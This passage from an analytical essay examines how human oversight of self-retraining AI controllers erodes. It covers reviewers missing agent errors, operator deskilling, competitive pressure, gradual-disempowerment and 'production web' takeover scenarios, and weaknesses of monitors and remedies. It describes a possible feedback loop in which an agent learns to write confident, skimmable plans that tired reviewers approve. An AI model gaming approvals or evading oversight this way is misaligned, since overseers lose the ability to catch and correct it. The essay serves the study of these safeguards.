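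This assumes that reviewers recognise a bad decision when they see it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology company asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most commonly because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed that it had done this.

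The researchers then built a new display, which listed what each task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve new participants used it to judge 48 answers, half of them wrong, and judged another 48 with the old display. Accuracy was 77 percent with the new display and 73 percent with the old one. But the paper's figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the old one.

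These numbers are imprecise because there were so few participants, and a trained operator who knows a plant well might do better. But the participants had about five minutes for each answer and knew that some answers might be wrong. A reviewer who has two minutes per decision, and who sees mostly sound decisions, has a harder job.

### When the controller changes

Test results go out of date when a controller changes. If engineers need three days to audit a version and the controller retrains every night, it will be three versions ahead when the audit ends. At one decision per second, it will also have made about 259,000 decisions during the audit.

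Nightly retraining keeps that gap constant, but recursive self-improvement would widen it. If the controller became good enough at improving itself to produce a new version every six hours, it would be twelve versions ahead by the time the same audit finished. Of the six ways to lose oversight, this one depends most on whether improvement accelerates.

Operators also need to understand the controller they have. Bainbridge noted that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Each time a controller changes itself, some of this knowledge may become wrong, and the operator isn't told which part.

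Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it grows too large to control. For example, a leaking pipe may show up only as a pump working harder. Engineers can learn to recognise such a pattern when a fixed controller compensates the same way each time, but a controller that retrains may compensate in a new way that removes the old warning sign.

A written explanation from the AI would help only if it were accurate and people read it critically. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. They spotted 39 percent of wrong answers when a flowchart showed the steps, and 65 percent when a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement. The tasks differed between the two displays, so this comparison is rough.

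### How operators lose their skills

Operators lose skill when automation does their work, even if the automation is slow and never changes. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has only monitored the automation for years may control the plant like a beginner, yet has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

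Bainbridge also cited studies in which even highly motivated people lost concentration after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on her work, explains that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

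In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop paying attention to them, and people who hand over the underlying work lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Their position paper reviews other research, much of it on chatbots and coding assistants. It supports Bainbridge's explanation but can't show how quickly a grid operator's skills would fade.

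Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because following a long plan while an agent carries it out is much harder than judging a search result. That is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but only studies that follow operators over several years could show whether they adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument about training matters most for systems that change themselves. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals such as whether users approve of their actions, and a tired supervisor may approve any plan that reads well. If the system learns from those approvals, it will produce more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next supervisor less likely to find a problem. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it. The loop cannot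 occur in a controller that never changes or in one that learns only from physical measurements such as voltage.

### When nobody can afford to switch the system off

A company can always disconnect a controller, but this helps only if something else can do the controller's job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies, arguing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, the paper argues, governments and companies will have less reason to serve them.

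In this argument, competition is enough to shrink oversight, even without recursive self-improvement, a sudden jump in ability or an AI that seeks power. Suppose two manufacturers use the same AI to buy parts, and one has its staff approve every change of supplier. If approval takes a day, the other gets the scarce parts first. The careful company then has to stop requiring approval or lose business, even if its managers still think the requirement is wise.

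Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells a more concrete story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that manages their staff and money, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that includes construction and utilities and needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops a version of the management software that can write software, including its own upgrades. By the time people realise that the companies' goals threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

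Critch varies the story to show that the outcome does not depend on any one company or machine. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence. Self-improvement makes the web more capable, but people could become just as dependent on software that engineers upgraded by hand.

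The weakest part of the story is its explanation of why AI managers would let their own shareholders starve. If the managers' goals were wrong from the start, the problem is the familiar one of designing AI that does what its owners want. Competition could also cause harm even if the managers were loyal. Each board might stop reviewing its AI manager's decisions because rival boards had stopped, even though all of them would prefer to continue. The boards would then need a common rule, and there is precedent for one. The trading-halt rules adopted after the flash crash applied on every US market, so no exchange could gain business by staying open.

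Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback that worsens the danger and leave out how people respond to what they expect a technology to do. Their resistance can slow the technology or change its direction before the worst effects arrive.

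Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies with growing economic power would also influence public opinion and the law. A government could tax AI companies to support people without jobs, but it would then depend more on those companies for revenue and less on its citizens. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* gives a similar answer to critics who expect the state or culture to correct the economy. It argues that all three would depend less on people at the same time.

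Jedlička's objection has some historical support, since regulators created the market safeguards in response to a crash. But people are more likely to react to a visible failure, such as a blackout, than to a gradual loss of operators' skills, which can continue for years without any event that would make people object. Neither side has tested its account, so the argument is more useful as a reason to watch for growing dependence than as a forecast.

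### What the remedies preserve

A safety envelope works at machine speed and applies to every version of a controller, so it still gives some protection when nobody can review an action or keep up with updates. But it does not control what controllers do within its limits. Suppose 1,000 controllers may each cut their plant's output by up to 1 MW at a time. If they all learn to react to the same signal, they could remove 1,000 MW within seconds, more than the 727 MW that disconnected near Badajoz during the Iberian blackout. Engineers therefore also need to limit the combined effect, and to revise these limits when they go out of date.

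Staged updates limit how many sites a bad version can affect. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends testing AI agents in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. A grid company could install a new version at 10 of its 1,000 sites for a week, then extend it or restore the old one. But if a fault would occur at each site about once a year, a week-long trial has an 83 percent chance of missing it at 10 sites and a 15 percent chance at 100. Either trial would miss a fault that appears only when most sites run the new version.

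Operators can roll back to a known version, but that can't undo a blackout, and the old version may no longer suit current conditions, as Knight Capital found when it rolled back its trading software.

An imposed delay gives people time to review an action or an update. Bainbridge wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they understand and work at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Working at that pace is reasonable for purchase orders but dangerous during a voltage collapse, where delaying updates is safer than delaying actions. Reviewers may still waste the extra time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's, so that its answer does not influence them. Companies also need a common rule on delays, or competition will push them to shorten the delays.

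Practising manual operation preserves the skills people need to take over and restart a system. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Half an hour in an eight-hour shift would be about 6 percent of operating time. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched to manual without permission whenever managers were away.

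Regular operation without the AI would also show whether a company could still switch it off. But practice does not make people fast enough for failures that develop within seconds, and no simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge concluded that if no reliable automatic response to such failures is possible and their consequences are unacceptable, people should not build the process.

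Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. A company could avoid most of this conflict by planting errors in training exercises and reviews of past decisions, not in live control.

AI supervisors could help with both speed and volume. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, describes automated monitors that watch an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and stop the agent or call a person. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that "guardian agents" could also watch for signs that human reviewers have stopped paying attention.

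False alarms would limit how much a supervisor can help. If the supervisor wrongly flags 1 percent of the 12,000 decisions an hour in the example above, reviewers get 120 false alarms an hour. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, only about one alarm in 100 is real, even if the supervisor catches every bad decision. Four reviewers could handle the alarms, but they would soon learn to expect each one to be false.

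Something also has to check the supervisor, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarm systems. If the supervisor uses the same model as the controller, both may make the same mistake. If it retrains too, engineers have two changing systems to test. Freezing the supervisor's code would keep their test results for it valid for longer, though the controller could still learn behaviour that nobody had trained the supervisor to detect.
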